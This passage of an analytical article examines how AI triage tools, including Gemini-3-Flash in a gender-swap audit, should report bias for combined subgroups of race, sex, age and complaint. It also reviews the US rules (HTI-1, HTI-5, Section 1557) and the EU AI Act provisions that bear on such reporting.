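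They also recommend that hospitals keep a log linking each of the model's suggestions to the level the nurse finally assigned. A hospital could then report both levels for each subgroup and check whether nurses correct the model's errors equally often in all of them.

The results of testing an AI tool alone can differ greatly from the decisions patients receive after clinicians review its output. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an opinion piece on US health-software rules, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI tools help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate was 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

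### Gemini-3-Flash as an example

Gemini-3-Flash is the best model for a worked example because it's the only one in EQUITRIAGE that Young and Matthews tested twice with identical full vignettes. The table shows their published figures under the standard prompt. A dash means they don't report a number.

| Patients | Pairs | Flips against the woman / the man | Flip rate (95% interval) | F/M ratio (95% interval) |
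|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,346 | 1,098 in total | 11.7% (11.1–12.4) | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
| White | — | — | 10.9% | 1.32 |
| Black | — | — | 12.8% | 1.46 |
| Hispanic | — | — | 13.3% | 1.40 |
| Asian | — | — | 12.3% | 1.14 |
| Aged 18–44 | — | — | 13.4% | 0.91 |
| Aged 45–64 | — | — | 10.4% | 1.66 |
| Aged 65 and over | — | — | 10.9% | 2.13 |
| Chest pain | — | — | — | 4.83 |
| Abdominal pain | — | — | — | 1.76 |
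| Trauma | — | — | — | 1.74 |
| Psychiatric | — | — | — | 1.20 |
| Recorded as ESI 1 | — | 75 / 37 | — | 2.03 |
| Any race within any age band | — | — | — | — |
| Any race or age band within any complaint | — | — | — | — |

The most important gap is in the second-to-last row. The F/M ratio already compares women with men, so a ratio for each race within each age band would cover race, gender and age together. Young and Matthews have the data to fill these 15 cells, because every vignette comes from a record that includes the patient's race and age.

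Nearly every row also omits the counts, although they would take up little space. The ESI 1 row includes them (75 and 37), so a reader can calculate that the ratio of 2.03 has a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 3.0. For Hispanic patients, a reader who wants the number of pairs has to search for a total that fits ten rounded figures from five models.

Gemini's noise floor of 0.4% comes from a different service than the main test, and Young and Matthews didn't measure it by subgroup.

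The researchers planned to report five fairness measures and set limits for them before the test, but they give values for only three. One of the missing measures is the gap between women and men in undertriage relative to the nurse's label. The other compares how often the model correctly or wrongly assigns ESI 1 or 2 to women and to men. These are the measures that would have separated undertriage from overtriage.

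To show the effect of race itself, an evaluation would need a second table from an audit that swapped race as well as gender.

### Which combinations to report

A full cross-tabulation reports a result for every combination of categories, so it leaves nobody out, and evaluators choose only the categories. But the cells quickly become very small as categories are added. Five racial categories, three age bands and eight complaints make 120 cells. EQUITRIAGE would have an average of 78 pairs per cell, about nine of which would flip at Gemini's flip rate.

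Leaving out complaint helps only a little. If a third of the 381 Asian pairs were for patients aged 65 or over, that cell would have about 16 flips. The sample could be much larger, because MIMIC-IV-ED has about 17,900 eligible stays by Asian patients. If a fifth of those stays were by patients aged 65 or over, using all of that fifth would give roughly 440 flips, and a measured ratio of 2.0 would have an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4.

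A second option is to choose a few subgroups in advance, such as women over 65 with chest pain, and sample enough cases to get a precise answer for each. This makes the best use of a limited budget, and the results need only a small correction for multiple testing. However, it can find problems only in the chosen subgroups. If Young and Matthews had tested only the two complaints they expected to show the largest gaps, they would have missed the gap for abdominal pain.

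The third option is to have a computer search all combinations for the worst-served subgroup. This can find a problem that nobody predicted, and it takes almost no time with a few hundred combinations. But the worst result among many is usually due partly to chance, so the evaluators have to test that subgroup again on new cases.

These options work best together. The main findings should come from subgroups chosen in advance. The full table of counts should go in a data file, which takes almost no extra work once the model has answered. A search can then suggest subgroups for the next audit. A hospital that can do only one of these should choose subgroups in advance, because a precise answer about older women with chest pain is more useful than 120 answers that could all be due to chance.

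### Objections to reporting by subgroup

Results from small subgroups can mislead. If an audit finds ten flips against older Asian women and five against older Asian men, the ratio is 2.0, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.9. News coverage would probably leave out the interval. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend treating analyses of combined groups as exploratory unless they come from large studies at several sites.

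That advice is sensible for describing small cells, but it doesn't justify withholding them. If five hospitals tested the same model and each published those counts, the total would be 50 flips to 25. The ratio would still be 2.0, with an interval of about 1.2 to 3.2, so chance would no longer be a good explanation. This calculation is possible only if hospitals publish the cell despite its small size.

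Automatic warnings based on small groups are a bigger problem. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest investigating whenever sensitivity, the share of urgent patients the model recognises, differs by more than five percentage points between groups. Their invented example has four groups of 80 to 200 urgent patients. At those sizes, a model with a true sensitivity of 85% in every group would still exceed the limit by chance about 70% of the time. The gap in their example is 21 points, with an interval from about 10 to 32, so it would justify an investigation. They also say that evaluators should consider uncertainty, but a better rule would include it, for example by requiring the whole interval to lie above five points.

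Privacy is a more serious obstacle for hospitals reporting on their own patients. If a table shows that a hospital admitted one Asian woman over 65 with a psychiatric emergency last month, her neighbours could learn private information about her. Medicare's policy is to hide counts from 1 to 10 in published data. If readers can work out a hidden count by subtracting the others from the total, the hospital has to hide at least one more. It can also combine several years of data, or give the full table to a regulator in confidence.

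An easier solution for audits that use MIMIC-IV-ED is to share each model's answers with the record numbers, under the same access agreement as the database. Other approved researchers could then link the answers to race, age and complaint and calculate results for any cell, without anyone publishing patient details. They still couldn't separate patients over 89 by age, because the database gives them all the same age.

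A developer may also choose flattering subgroups, even if it names them in advance. Gemini's F/M ratios were 0.91 for ages 18 to 44 and 1.66 for ages 45 to 64. Combining everyone under 65 into one band would give a ratio of about 1.12, with an interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.29. That would suggest no clear bias among younger patients and hide the gap for women in their fifties. Someone other than the developer should set the bands, ideally the same ones for every product so that purchasers can also compare models.

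The last objection is that targets for different subgroups can conflict. Chouldechova's theorem implies that some inequality is unavoidable when groups have different admission rates. But reporting the figures doesn't oblige anyone to equalise them, and it lets a hospital see which kind of inequality it is accepting.

Some targets also conflict less than others. Besides the five-point limit, Alamoudi and colleagues suggest a minimum sensitivity of 80% for every group. A developer could remove the gap in their example by making the model as bad for the other three groups as it is for minority-ethnic patients in the most deprived areas. The model would then miss about 77 more of the 470 urgent patients in those three groups, without helping anyone. Meeting the 80% minimum requires finding more urgent patients in the groups below it, and meeting it for one group doesn't prevent meeting it for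 another. This usually increases overtriage, so the evaluation has to report that too.

### What studies report and what guidelines ask for

Published studies rarely come close to this standard. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a scoping review of AI triage in emergency departments that found limited demographic breakdowns and no analyses of combined attributes. Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and found that the equity results were projections based on assumptions, not observed outcomes. They call for checking calibration within subgroups before routine use.

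Language-model studies look at bias more often, but usually one attribute at a time. Young and Matthews cite a systematic review by Omar and colleagues of 24 studies of medical language models, in which 93.7% reported gender bias and 90.9% racial bias. These percentages can't both be out of 24. They fit 15 of 16 studies for gender and 10 of 11 for race, which would mean that 8 of the 24 didn't test gender and 13 didn't test race. The figures also don't show how many studies tested the two together.

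Guidelines for researchers call for more than most studies provide. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for clinical prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for studies of language models in health care, builds on it. STANDING Together, a December 2024 set of recommendations on health datasets, calls for researchers to identify the groups most at risk of harm and evaluate how the technology performs for those groups.

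All three are voluntary and leave the choice of groups largely to the researchers. A study could therefore follow TRIPOD+AI's recommendation by comparing women with men and White patients with Asian patients, without reporting results for Asian women separately. Journals could prevent this by requiring the table of counts for publication.

### US rules

Since January 2025, the federal rule HTI-1 has required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic lists some of them, such as who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. The required facts also cover fairness, but HTI-1 doesn't specify which groups to compare or how, so a developer could comply without reporting on any combination of race, sex and age.

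The requirement is about to end. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a rule called HTI-5. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removes both the disclosures and developers' duty to manage the risks of their tools. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October. That falls on Sunday 27 December, and Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as Monday 28 December.

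ONC's earlier proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14. The final rule still ends the AI disclosures, although according to Nonalgorithmic a large majority of the public comments opposed ending them.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal non-discrimination rule. The first reason is weak for subgroup results, because the committee that decides whether to buy the tool would look up a table of F/M ratios, even though no triage nurse would do so with a patient waiting. Nonalgorithmic points out that hospitals can still demand the same information in their purchase contracts,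 and again with every model update. They could also ask for the eight items above.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers report performance by characteristics such as sex, age and race. But FDA guidance isn't binding, even in final form, and many of the decision-support tools built into electronic health records fall outside the agency's device review.

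The non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds. The version in the Federal Register (2024) has a section on patient care decision support tools. According to the Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule requires providers to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and similar tools in care. A language model that receives a patient's age and sex at triage would be an obvious tool to check.

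A court has since struck down parts of the rule. In June 2026, the US health department said it can't enforce those parts to the extent that they treat gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination (HHS, 2026). In the accompanying announcement, it described the rule's core protections as still in effect. The change matters for transgender patients, whom few triage audits include, but it doesn't remove protection against discrimination based on race, age, or being a woman or a man.

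The 2024 rule also goes further than the court did in the General Motors case that Crenshaw criticised. Its general ban covers discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability "or any combination thereof". A hospital could therefore break the rule by using a tool that disadvantages older Asian women, even if the tool is fair on average to women, Asian patients and older patients. But the rule doesn't require anyone to publish results for those combinations, or even for single attributes.

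Hospitals must look for discrimination, but developers have the test results, and the certification rules no longer require developers to disclose them after 28 December. A large academic hospital could run its own counterfactual audit, but a small rural one probably couldn't and would depend on what its contract says.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases. They must also, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. This is closer to a reporting requirement than anything left in the US rules, but the Act doesn't specify the groups or require results for combinations of attributes.

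A hospital can also take on the developer's obligations under the Act, including those on bias and documentation, if it turns a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't classed as high-risk into a triage tool.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these obligations, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Results by race will be hard to produce in much of Europe, because many hospitals don't record it. The Greek hospital in Nedos and colleagues' comparison of seven models had no data on ethnicity. The Act allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect bias, but that doesn't help if the data don't exist. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, because the researcher writes the patient's race into the case. They could show whether a model treats an Asian woman differently from a White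 man with the same symptoms, but not whether it misses more emergencies among the hospital's real Asian patients.
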